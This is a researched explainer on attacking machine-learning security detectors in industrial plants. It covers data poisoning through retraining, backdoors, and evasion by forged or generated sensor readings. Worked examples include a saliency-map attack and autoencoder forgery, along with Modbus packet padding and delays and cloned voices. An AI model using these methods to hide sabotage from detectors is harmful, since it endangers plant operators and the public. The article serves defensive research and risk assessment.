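# Deceiving AI-based security systems with poisoned data, synthetic data and cloned voices

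## How AI-based security systems work and where an attacker can reach them

An AI-based security system is software that learns from recorded examples to tell ordinary activity from hostile activity. Some of these systems scan network traffic for intruders or files for malicious code. Others monitor the sensor readings of a waterworks for signs of sabotage, or check that a speaker is who they claim to be. A learning algorithm derives the system's decision rules from the examples, which gives attackers an opening that hand-written rules do not. An attacker who can alter the model's input, or the examples it learns from, can change its decisions without changing its code.

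Attacks on machine-learning systems are older than the current wave of AI. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) find early cases of evasion, which changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model misclassifies it, in work on spam filters from 2004. They date the first poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a model learns from, to 2006 and 2008. The targets were a program that wrote computer-worm signatures and a spam filter.

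A mistake does more harm when the model protects machinery. An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment or power supply. A detector, such as an intrusion detection system, is a learned model that labels traffic, files or sensor readings as normal or as an attack.

### One reading, from the tank to the alarm

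The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore is a small working water plant that researchers built so they could attack it. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes how data move through it. A sensor measures the water level in the raw-water tank and sends the reading over a local network to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs one stage of the process by reading sensors and sending commands to valves and pumps. A second network connects the six controllers, one per stage, to a supervisory workstation. Engineers call this layer SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Operators monitor the process on control-room displays and can manually override the controllers from the workstation. A server called the historian records the values of all 51 sensors and actuators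 once a second.

The detector is usually at the end of this chain. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) models a plant where the workstation gathers readings from the controllers and passes them to the detector, which labels each moment as safe or under attack. An alarm then goes to a person. Automatic blocking is possible, but in a plant it can do more damage than the suspected attack.

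The controller, display, historian and detector all rely on reported numbers and have no other access to the water. Goh and colleagues exploited this in a test attack by falsifying the level of a third-stage tank so that it read 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. Because the tank appeared to have a surplus, the controller kept a pump running while the real level fell below the low mark. A longer attack would have emptied the tank and damaged the pump.

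That attack deceived a controller. To deceive a detector as well, the attacker has to make the readings look normal as a set while the process goes wrong. The effect depends on where the readings are changed. Changing values between the controller and the workstation falsifies the display, the archive and the detector's input, while the controller still acts on the true reading.

Industrial equipment can stay in service for up to 30 years, and many of its communication protocols offer little encryption or authentication, so a device on the network can often send a false value without proving its identity. Replacing the equipment is expensive, while adding a detector that only monitors network traffic is cheap, which explains much of the detector's appeal. But such a detector relies on data from the unprotected network, including any false values sent over it.

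### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal activity and attacks. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a review of 609 papers on industrial detectors, describes a classifier that inspects packets sent over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. It takes each packet's source, destination, length and commanded value, and learns which combinations go with attacks. Examples of attacks are hard to get because somebody has to attack the plant while recording, which is difficult to arrange in a working power station. A classifier trained on 35 types of attack may also well miss a type that was not among them.

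An anomaly detector trains only on normal data and raises an alarm when new data deviate too far from them. Lamberts and colleagues give the example of a tank with an inlet valve. Software can learn a rule from a long record of normal operation that whenever the valve is open, the water is below its maximum level. An open valve on a full tank breaks this rule, so the detector responds to an overflow even though its training data contained none.

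Anomaly detection suits industrial plants because their operations are repetitive. Normal operation is also much easier to record than a comprehensive set of attacks (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*). However, an anomaly detector measures only how unusual activity is, so it may flag a worn pump and miss a careful attack. It also treats everything in its training record as normal, including anything an intruder managed to leave there.

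### The autoencoder's alarm rule

One widely studied anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into fewer numbers and then rebuild the input from them. Because the compressed form can't hold every detail, the network relies on regularities in the training data, such as pressure rising with flow. It rebuilds readings that follow these regularities almost exactly but makes larger errors on readings that break them.

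Call the input x and the rebuilt version x′. With n sensors, the error is the squared distance between the two:

error = (x₁ − x₁′)² + (x₂ − x₂′)² + … + (xₙ − xₙ′)²

An alarm sounds when the error exceeds a threshold t. Erba and colleagues divide the sum by n to get the mean squared error, which only rescales t.

Suppose a pipe has a flow meter and a pressure gauge, both scaled from 0 to 1, whose values are always nearly equal in normal operation. An autoencoder that can keep only one number can store their average and rebuild both values from it. If the alarm threshold t is 0.01, a normal reading of (0.62, 0.58) raises no alarm, because the network rebuilds it as (0.60, 0.60) and the error is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. If the flow meter shows 0.80 while the gauge shows 0.20, the network rebuilds the reading as (0.50, 0.50). The error is then 0.30² + 0.30² = 0.18, well above t, and the alarm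 sounds. Neither value is unusual by itself, so separate upper and lower limits on each sensor could have let both through.

If an attacker forges the gauge to read 0.80 as well, the error drops to zero. If the attacker slips enough mismatched pairs into the training data, the network may learn to rebuild them. Real detectors make this harder by checking many more values. The autoencoder that Ozbek and colleagues tested on SWaT took 44 at a time, and a second version rebuilt windows of 30 consecutive readings, so a forgery also had to match recent readings.

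If engineers set the threshold t at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal data, one normal reading in 200 will still exceed it. A plant that takes a reading every second will then produce about 430 false alerts a day. Ozbek and colleagues chose their thresholds by measuring performance on a separate labelled set that included attacks. So even a detector trained only on normal data may need correctly labelled attacks to set its threshold.

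### Counting hits and misses

Take a detector that watches a plant for 1,000 minutes, 100 of them under attack (the counts are invented).

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way (100 minutes) | 80 | 20 |
| Normal operation (900 minutes) | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of attacks caught, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share missed, here 20%. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set off an alarm, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

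Most studies lead with F1, which depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. If the same detector, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, ran for 100,000 minutes (about ten weeks) that included 100 minutes of attack, it would still catch 80 of the attack minutes. But it would also raise 4,995 false alarms, so precision would fall to 1.6% and F1 to 0.03. Attacks made up 12% of the SWaT records that Ozbek and colleagues pooled for most of their tests, a far larger share than a working plant should expect.

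Detectors also make many errors when nobody is trying to deceive them. The eleven anomaly detectors in that study, trained on clean SWaT data, had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.88 and false-negative rates between 14% and 42%. The false-negative rates sound worse than they are because they count individual records or short windows rather than whole attacks. For example, a ten-minute attack fills 600 one-second records. A detector that misses the first 120 and flags the rest has a false-negative rate of 20%, but it still catches the attack after two minutes, a delay that may or may not matter depending on the tank.

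### Five points of entry

*Live inputs* are the most direct point of attack. Erba and colleagues list several ways an attacker can reach them to evade detection: attaching a device to the plant network, intercepting the link to a remote substation, taking over a controller, or exploiting a flaw in the historian or the machine that runs the detector.

*Stored training data* can be damaged at several points. Ozbek and colleagues list historian exports, archived sensor traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' notes and automatic preprocessing. The damage can be accidental, as when an engineer carelessly merges two exports and records from an attack end up in the normal archive. Contamination means bad records that enter the data, by malice or by mistake, without having been optimised against the model. An intruder can also exploit the historian without changing anything in it.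 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends protecting it because attackers could use its contents to train their own models to produce fake sensor readings.

*Labels* tell a classifier which training examples are attacks, so an attacker who flips them can train it to classify attacks as normal. The correct label can also be debatable. Goh and colleagues labelled the SWaT dataset from a log of when each attack began and ended, but an attack's physical effects can continue after it ends, and it is unclear how to label the data from that period. An anomaly detector's training set has only one label, "normal", which every record in the set receives by default.

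Detectors need *retraining* because the plants they monitor change. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly with agencies in six other countries, lists the drift of process models over time among the risks of using AI in plants. One remedy is online retraining, which regularly updates a detector on data collected while the system runs. Live inputs then become training data, so an attacker who could previously only forge readings gains a way to change the model. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, describes deliberate exploitation of drift as a form of long-term poisoning.

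*Spoken instructions* bypass the sensors. The attacker gives a command to a machine with a microphone or to a person on the telephone. Speech recognition turns speech into words or commands, whoever is speaking, while speaker verification decides whether a voice belongs to an enrolled person. A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Attackers use it against speaker verification, since they don't need it to command a machine that accepts commands from anyone. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) notes that crafted audio has got past voice-recognition systems and that voice assistants can pick up commands inaudible to people.

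### What the attacker wants and knows

Someone attacking a plant usually wants the security system to miss the attack. The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev et al., current edition March 2025) classifies this as an integrity violation, in which the model produces the output that suits the attacker. The attacker can cause this through poisoning before training or evasion after it.

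False alarms are the opposite error, and they can also help an attacker. CSET warns that an attacker could generate them until operators stop reacting, and then carry out the real attack. A single induced false alarm is also an integrity violation. A flood that makes the detector useless comes closer to what NIST calls an availability breakdown, in which people lose timely and reliable access to a service. The third class in the taxonomy, privacy compromise, covers theft of training data or the model. It matters to a plant mainly because an attacker can use a stolen copy of the model to rehearse in private.

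A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned data, that makes a model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Ordinary tests will not reveal it because the model performs correctly without the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use, although someone who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor.

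How much the attacker knows matters as much as the aim. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. Few real intruders know this much, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internal workings and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere between these two. In the experiments of Ozbek and colleagues, for example, the attacker knows which measurements the detector uses and roughly how it was built, and can reach the training data but not the deployed detector.

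Industrial plants complicate these categories. Many black-box methods work by trial and error, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the taxonomy. Erba and colleagues rule out this approach for a plant because each failed attempt could raise the alarm. Their black-box attacker cannot practise on the detector and has only recorded traffic and the knowledge that the defence uses deep learning. An attack that works under these limits is better evidence of real danger than a white-box attack with a higher success rate.

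### Why so many studies use SWaT

SWaT, a water treatment plant run by the research centre iTrust, opened in March 2015 with money from Singapore's Ministry of Defence and guidance from the national water agency, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. It treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, from intake and chemical dosing through two kinds of filtration. For the dataset, the team ran the plant continuously for eleven days, seven in normal operation and four under attack, and collected 946,722 records. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, of which 26 each targeted a single sensor or actuator. iTrust's dataset page lists 41 attacks.

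Before SWaT, researchers had little data to work with because plant operators rarely release any. The older public collections came from ordinary computer networks or very small laboratory rigs, and some of the rig datasets contained accidental patterns that gave the attacks away. SWaT offered a realistic process and a full week of clean operation, the kind of data an anomaly detector needs for training. Lamberts and colleagues found that 9% of the 609 papers they reviewed used SWaT, a large share given that only a third used any public dataset. The main alternative, a recording of a miniature gas pipeline, has no separate stretch of normal data.

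SWaT is popular, but its attacks were never repeated, so the data are nearly useless for judging how reliably a detector catches one particular kind. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) measured the sharpest jump between consecutive readings in short windows of data, on a normalised scale. In SWaT, the median was 0.216 in normal operation and 0.032 during attacks, which is consistent with an attacker freezing readings in place. In HAI, a dataset from a different testbed, the median rose during attacks, from 1.73 to 2.15. A detector can therefore score well on SWaT by reacting to readings that are too still, and that score is weak evidence that it would catch a sudden surge in another system.

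## Three views of how serious the danger is

A detector that scores well on recorded attacks may still fail against someone who is trying to deceive it, and specialists disagree about how much this should worry the people who run a plant or a network. Some argue that learned detectors are easy to deceive and that installing one gives attackers a new way in. Others hold that most published attacks work less well outside the laboratory. A third view is that the weakness lies in how people and machines decide what to act on, so better detectors would not fix it. Several works contain arguments for more than one view.

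### Learned detectors are soft targets

A hand-written rule might close a valve when the water in a tank passes 800 millimetres. An attacker can falsify the level readings, but false readings can't change the limit. A learned detector has no such fixed limit, because it learns what is normal from the same sensors and networks that the attacker is trying to control.

Retraining a detector can make it easier to deceive. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, consider an attacker who wants to report a tank as nearly empty while it overflows. A detector trained on accurate data would raise an alarm because the false level does not fit the rest of the process. The attacker therefore starts with smaller false readings that trigger no alarm, and the plant stores them as normal data. Each round of retraining on this data can shift the detector a little further, so that it accepts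 a larger false reading.

Using a second model to detect manipulated inputs is as hard as building a classifier that resists them, according to a theoretical result that Vassilev and colleagues cite. They also cite an impossibility result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, and a careful attacker tries to create that overlap. Training on manipulated examples helps but usually reduces accuracy on clean data. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as resisting very small changes to an input.

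None of this shows that a detector makes a plant less safe. If a detector only watches, a plant whose detector is deceived is no worse off than a plant without one. The danger grows only if installing the detector changes something else, and CISA and its partner agencies describe several ways this can happen. Operators may come to rely on the model, miss whatever it misses, and lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. Some industrial devices with built-in AI need an internet connection, which can give an intruder a new path into the network. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), the CSET brief on industrial attacks, adds that plants may be letting software manage their processes just as attackers gain a way to deceive it. The case for a "new way in" is strongest where a plant has made these changes, and weak where the detector only adds to existing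 monitoring.

### Real conditions blunt most attacks

Much of the research on evasion began with images, where an attacker can change any pixel by any small amount. The usual method uses the model's gradient to find the small changes to an input that would most increase the model's error. Attackers have much less freedom to make such changes to network traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023, revised March 2026) describes the obstacles in detail.

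An intrusion detector typically works on features, which are numbers that software computes from the traffic, such as the length of the longest packet in a connection. An outside attacker cannot edit these numbers and can only send packets in the hope of producing the right ones, usually without knowing which features the detector uses. Some features can take only a limited range of values, since a flag is either 0 or 1 and a packet's length cannot be negative. Others depend on the target, such as the number of packets it sends back. Many are linked, so changing one also changes others, which may make the traffic look more suspicious.

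The altered traffic must also still work as an attack. If the attacker changes a length value in a packet's header, the receiving machine may discard the packet as faulty. If the attacker rewrites the contents of an SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database, the rewriting will probably remove the harmful command. elShehaby and Matrawy arrange these requirements in an attack tree, a diagram of the steps needed to reach a goal. The tree joins keeping the packet valid and keeping it harmful with an "and", which means the attacker must do both.

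Outsiders get no feedback either, because a detector sends its alerts to the security team. Some studies assume the attacker has enough control over the detector to test inputs on it. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could succeed by simple trial and error, and that this is no longer a machine learning problem. They also expect frequent retraining to make evasion harder, since an attack computed for last month's model may fail on this month's.

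In a plant, the physical process also limits what an attacker can do. Kravchik and Shabtai consider it more realistic for an attacker to control a remote sensor than to break into the protected network behind the controller. An attacker at the sensor sends the same false value to both the controller and the detector, so they can't use one reading to drive the pump and another to avoid detection. Every reading sent to poison the detector also affects the process.

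A destructive attack also needs engineering knowledge. Cary and Cebul point out that an attacker who wants to burst a pipe has to know how much pressure it can bear, which pumps feed it and which safety devices protect it. Some attackers have spent up to seven months inside a target before acting. Much of what they learn is useless elsewhere, because two factories that make the same product may have very different control systems. A mechanical relief valve with no network connection will also open at its set pressure regardless of what the detector reports.

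Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers face whole systems, in which a model is one component among several layers of defence, and that they choose the route to their goal that takes the least money and effort. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also raises the question of whether a published "real-world" attack, if it worked, would give a real attacker anything worth having. Someone who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to spend months studying a detector.

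These arguments mainly cast doubt on elaborate attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that simple tricks, some of them decades old, still get past working detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks on network detectors impractical, but it considers blind changes, made without knowledge of the model or feedback, practical and trivially easy. elShehaby and Matrawy agree that blind changes are feasible, though they consider the results inconsistent. Their analysis covers only evasion of network detectors, so it doesn't settle how hard poisoning is. It also applies imperfectly to sensor readings, which can take any value within a range.

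### The weak point is the decision

A caller who sounds like the shift manager might tell an operator to open a valve. If the control room acts on a familiar voice alone, software that catches nine cloned voices in ten will still miss the tenth, and the operator will open the valve. The deception can fail even when the software misses the cloned voice if the operator has to call the manager back on a known number and check the tank on a separate gauge. The same reasoning applies to an alarm or a sensor reading that people or machines act on without independent proof.

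Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that "detection-centric security is fundamentally insufficient" for AI agents that control or advise on physical processes. An agent here is software that takes in data, reasons about them and acts through tools or machinery. Older replay attacks could only repeat recorded readings, but a generative model can produce new ones that are consistent with the physics, so an anomaly detector may not flag them. Requiring a person's approval does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker can forge the evidence that person relies on.

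Detection can also take too long. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective relay in a power grid that works on a four-millisecond cycle. One way to authenticate a recording is to look for the faint trace of the mains frequency, which takes 15 to 20 seconds of signal. This method might authenticate an operator's spoken command, but it is too slow for the relay's control loop. Hatami and colleagues would rather base trust on physical checks and on provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from.

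In *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Muhammad Irfan points out that a provenance credential can show a recording's origin and handling but can't prove that its content is true. A deliberately miscalibrated sensor would pass a provenance check, because its false readings come from that sensor. Irfan's concern is what he calls decision integrity. In the failures he describes, the network stays up and the logs look normal while everyone works from a false premise. He argues that before deploying AI in a high-risk setting, an organisation should stage a deception and see whether its people and software still agree on what is happening, who has authority and what action is authorised.

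Independent proof has limits, however. Ringing back takes time that an operator may not have in an emergency, and a second gauge adds little if it reports through the network the attacker already controls. Procedure cannot replace detection either, because no crew could verify every reading in a plant by hand, so a detector still has to pick out the few that deserve a check. Hatami and colleagues are also writing about agents that can act. Their conclusion applies to a detector that merely alerts a person to the extent that the person treats the absence of an alert as proof of safety.

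### Where the views agree and where they part

The three views are compatible. The model may be easy to fool, few attackers may find it worth the trouble, and the damage from an attack may depend on how the operators respond. CISA and its partners combine elements of each view in their guidance. They warn that attackers can manipulate AI models to bypass safety measures, and they say that ordinary protections such as access control still apply. They also advise plants to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

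The three views lead to different spending priorities. Hardening the model, tightening ordinary network security and rewriting control-room procedures compete for the same budget, and the best choice depends on five factual questions.

One question is whether altered inputs still work under real constraints. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) distinguishes a weakness in the model from an attack that someone could carry out. An experiment that changes a detector's features directly, without checking that real traffic could produce them, demonstrates only the weakness. The argument that detectors are soft targets requires inputs that remain valid and harmful and that work against a detector the attacker can't query. If such inputs are easy to make, the obstacles that elShehaby and Matrawy list would matter much less.

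Disagreement over the danger of poisoning is largely about retraining. One argument is that retraining gives attackers a way to corrupt the model, and the other is that it keeps changing the model they are trying to fool. Both can be right, since the same update might spoil a prepared evasion and admit poisoned data. The open questions are whether false readings can enter the training set and whether their effect persists through later rounds of clean data. Kravchik and Shabtai assume that the plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm, which limits how far off each false reading can be. The answers to these questions from Kravchik's studies have changed over time.

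Cloned voices avoid some of the constraints that limit other voice attacks. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, explain that closed models, query limits and the distortion of sound in a room all hinder attacks that hide computed noise in audio. A clone requires samples of the victim's speech but no knowledge of the model that verifies it. Whether the machine or person at the other end obeys the clone remains in dispute and depends partly on what else they check.

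It is hard to establish from the public record how often such attacks happen. A successful deception raises no alarm, and an investigator who later finds the intrusion may not be able to tell whether the attacker fooled the detector, because detectors also miss attacks when nobody is trying to deceive them. Apruzzese and colleagues, though sceptical, concede that some real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

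Finally, the seriousness of an attack depends on what still works after the detector has failed. A rare attack can justify heavy spending if nothing else would prevent a false reading from leading to a burst pipe, while a common one may be tolerable if an independent safeguard stops it. Much also depends on whether the remaining safeguards share the detector's data or network. Cary and Cebul note that attackers can reach safety equipment connected to the plant network, although identifying and disabling it takes considerable intelligence work. Hatami and colleagues offer a framework for choosing defences to suit a particular system.

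## Can altered or synthetic inputs get past a working detector?

Researchers have repeatedly got altered readings and packets past trained detectors, mostly using recorded data but in at least one case on a running testbed. Whether real conditions weaken these attacks depends on how much of the plant an attacker must control and how much they must know.

### Evasion as a constrained search

Let x be the readings that an attack produces, and let f be a detector that labels x an attack. The attacker looks for the smallest change d that meets three conditions:

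- f(x + d) = normal
- the plant or network could really produce every value in x + d
- the attack still does its harm

"Smallest" can mean the fewest values changed, the smallest maximum change to any one value, or the shortest straight-line distance between x and x + d.

*FEVA-ICS*, a June 2026 benchmark by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, turns the second condition into rules for sensor data. Each value must stay within its sensor's valid range, and the change d must vary by less than a set limit from one moment to the next. A thermometer reading that jumps from 10 to 50 degrees in one time step would probably trip a safety mechanism regardless of the detector's output. Many detectors also read overlapping windows of time, so a reading that appears in several windows must have the same change in each. Ghosh and colleagues do not alter the records of pumps and valves, because the attack does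 its damage through those devices.

To evade a classifier, the attacker lowers its score for "attack". If the detector is an autoencoder, the attacker instead has to find readings that the network can rebuild well, as Erba and colleagues explain.

### The saliency-map method on a toy detector

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a method for choosing which input values to change. Papernot and colleagues designed it for images. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites a success rate of 97% from changing about 4% of the values in each input.

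Imagine a detector that watches a pump through three readings, each scaled from 0 to 1. An intruder has partly closed a valve while the pump runs, so the pressure is high and the flow is low. The detector computes

attack score = 2 × pressure − 3 × flow − motor current

and raises an alarm if the result is above zero. The normal score is the same number with its sign reversed. With pressure at 0.9, flow at 0.3 and current at 0.4, the attack score is 1.8 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the alarm sounds.

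JSMA first computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each score changes as each input rises. It then gives each input a saliency, which is zero if raising the input would lower the normal score or raise the attack score. Otherwise, the saliency is the product of the two scores' rates of change, ignoring the minus sign.

| Reading | Slope of normal score | Slope of attack score | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
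| Pressure | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Flow | +3 | −3 | 9 |
| Motor current | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Flow has the highest saliency, so the method raises the reported flow by a small step, here 0.1. The attack score drops to 0.2, then to −0.1 after a second step, and the detector labels the reading normal. In a neural network the slopes change after every step, so the method recomputes the table each time. It stops when the label flips or when it has changed as many inputs as the attacker allows.

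If the attacker can forge only the motor current, and the motor cannot draw more than 0.8, raising the reported current to that limit lowers the score to 0.1, which still triggers the alarm. The model is as weak as before, but these constraints prevent the attack from succeeding.

JSMA uses the slopes of the detector's output with respect to its inputs, so the attacker needs access to the model. An attacker without access can train a substitute model on similar data, use it to compute the changes, and hope that they also fool the real detector. If they do, researchers say the attack transfers.

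### What a packet and a tank do not allow

An image remains valid after a few pixels are changed, but a small change to a message in Modbus, an industrial protocol, can make the message invalid or change what it does. The header states the length of what follows, some messages also contain a count of their data bytes, and the whole message cannot exceed 260 bytes. An attacker who adds a data byte therefore has to correct the length, and the byte count if there is one. Changing the function code turns the message into a different command.

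Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, argue that the usual measures of a small change mean little for network traffic and industrial plants. Attackers cannot alter encrypted packet fields, and in a plant they can alter only the channels they have compromised. The size of a change matters mainly if a person is also watching the display, since a change big enough to fool the software may be visible to the operator.

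Sensor readings are also linked by physical laws. If a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, an inflow of 3 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 1, its level must rise by a metre an hour. An attacker who wants to hide an overflow could report a steady level of half a metre, a normal value, but the two flow meters would still show a net inflow of 2 cubic metres an hour. To remove the contradiction, the attacker would have to forge a flow reading as well, which may then disagree with readings from the next tank downstream.

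### Two early tests

In *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021) tried JSMA on recordings from a scaled-down power grid with 128 measured features. They assumed the attacker was an insider, the chief network engineer, who had the dataset and knew the features but not the detector's algorithm. They computed the changes on a substitute neural network and tested them on two classifiers, a random forest and a J48 decision tree.

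The most damaging settings cut the F1 score by 6 points for the random forest and 11 for J48. Those drops are modest, and both classifiers were already performing poorly. They had scored 0.94 and 0.87 in cross-validation on the training data, but only 0.61 and 0.60 on the separate, unaltered test data. Some JSMA settings helped the defender by raising J48's score to 0.63. An insider who could not see the detector's output would have had no way to tell which settings would lower its score.

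Zizzo and colleagues gave their attacker far more knowledge. They trained a recurrent neural network on normal data from the first stage of SWaT, which has one tank, to predict the next flow and level readings. The detector added up its prediction errors over time and raised an alarm when the total crossed a threshold. It caught a real attack meant to overflow the tank.

The attacker hid that overflow by forging the valve and pump states sent to the detector, leaving the sensor readings alone. The forged states made the rising water look like the expected result of normal operation. The error totals for both sensors stayed below the alarm level until the forgery stopped, when the true states reappeared and the error spiked. This was one attack on one tank, by an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector and the process. In a 2020 follow-up, the same group hid SWaT attacks by compromising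 an average of 2.87 out of 12 sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026). That attack also needed the detector's gradients.

### Replayed and generated readings

A replay attack plays back readings recorded when the plant was running normally. Erba and colleagues tested a version in which an attack starting at ten in the morning sends readings recorded from ten in the morning on an earlier day, since water use tends to repeat daily. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector but must control almost all the sensors. When the attacker could forge fewer than 95% of the features, the replay led to more alarms, because old values from the forged sensors did not match live values from the rest.

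The two-sensor pipe from the first section shows why. Suppose the flow meter correctly reads 0.80 and the attacker replays yesterday's pressure of 0.55. The autoencoder rebuilds both values as 0.675, so the error is 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.031, three times the alarm threshold. To pass, the forged pressure has to track the current flow.

An attacker can generate sensor readings meant to get past a working detector. The attacker first listens to normal traffic and trains an autoencoder on it. During the attack, the autoencoder converts live readings into versions that fit the learned pattern of normal operation, changing mainly the anomalous part. A clean-up step then rounds each pump's status to on or off and sets the speed of any stopped pump to zero. This all takes milliseconds, so the attacker can forge readings as they arrive. The attacker never uses the real detector, assuming that any detector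 trained on the same plant will have learned much the same physical rules.

Erba and colleagues also built a white-box attack. It repeatedly uses a copy of the detector to find which sensor contributes most to the error, then tries other values within that sensor's normal range.

The main test used WADI, a real water distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 monitored sensors. Forging just 4 of them cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The detector already missed about a third of the attack records before the forgery, and afterwards it missed 88%. The generated readings also worked against two other kinds of neural network, and the researchers ran their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed. These results are the strongest evidence that synthetic readings can hide an attack in progress.

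### Fourteen detectors in one benchmark

To test how widespread the weakness is, Ghosh and colleagues attacked 14 detectors, from simple decision trees to neural networks, using data from SWaT and from BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network. Their main method, CorrShift, takes a batch of consecutive records, a minute's worth in SWaT, and shifts one sensor's readings by 1% of its range. It shifts other sensors in the same direction if they usually rise with the first, and in the opposite direction if they usually fall when it rises. It repeats this for each sensor, has the detector label every version and keeps the one that causes the most errors.

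Recall fell to zero or almost zero in 10 of the 14 detectors. One neural network had caught 99% of attack records in the clean data but none after the shift. Ghosh and colleagues blame decision boundaries skewed by unbalanced training data, which leave many records so close to a boundary that a tiny change moves them across it.

Some detectors still caught most attacks, but they also raised many false alarms. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, kept a recall of 100%, and Ghosh and colleagues count it among the more resilient models. But it labelled every record an attack, so its output gave an operator no useful information. A neural network that smooths its input before classifying it did better, catching 98% of attack records, though its precision fell from 96% to 27%. The last two detectors caught 37%. False alarms rose because CorrShift is designed to get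 normal records classified as attacks as well as attacks classified as normal.

Two of the method's assumptions favour the attacker. CorrShift needs the detector's output for every trial, although failed trials in a plant could set off the alarm. It also enforces physical constraints only loosely, because Ghosh and colleagues used correlations between sensors instead of modelling the whole process. Two readings can move together and still be physically inconsistent. The shift is constant within a batch but can jump between batches.

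Altered records often fool more than one detector, which weakens the first objection. In three of four pairings, between 74% and 96% of the records altered to fool one detector also fooled a second. The rate was only 12% in the fourth pairing, where the first detector judged windows of time and the second judged single moments. An attacker with a good guess at how the target divides up time might therefore do all the practising on other detectors.

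### Changing the packets themselves

An attacker trying to evade a network detector can alter only real packets. *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations* (Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, 2026) keeps to this limit. It assumes that the attacker controls one machine and knows a classifier monitors the network, but cannot see the features it uses or the alarms it raises.

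Galli and colleagues altered malicious messages in recordings from a simulated Modbus network and tested whether three tree-based classifiers still detected them. One alteration delayed the messages without changing their order. The other padded them with empty bytes, correcting the length fields and staying under the protocol's maximum. Detection fell below 50% in 31 of 45 combinations of classifier, alteration and attacker position.

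The random forest's detection rate depends heavily on the attacker's position. The figures are the share of malicious traffic records detected when every malicious message is delayed, padded or both.

| Machine the attacker controls | Unaltered | Delayed | Padded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the plant network | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Operator's terminal | 83% | 22% | 79% | 82% |
| Field device | 92% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

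Delaying traffic does not help an attacker evade detection from outside the network, where timing already varies, but it is very effective from inside, where machines poll each other at fixed intervals. At the operator's terminal, adding padding to the delay removed nearly all of its benefit. An attacker without feedback would not know that the padding had made evasion less effective.

Galli and colleagues edited recordings so that the altered messages follow the protocol's rules, but they did not send them to a device. Their claim that the attacks would still cause harm is therefore based on the messages following those rules.

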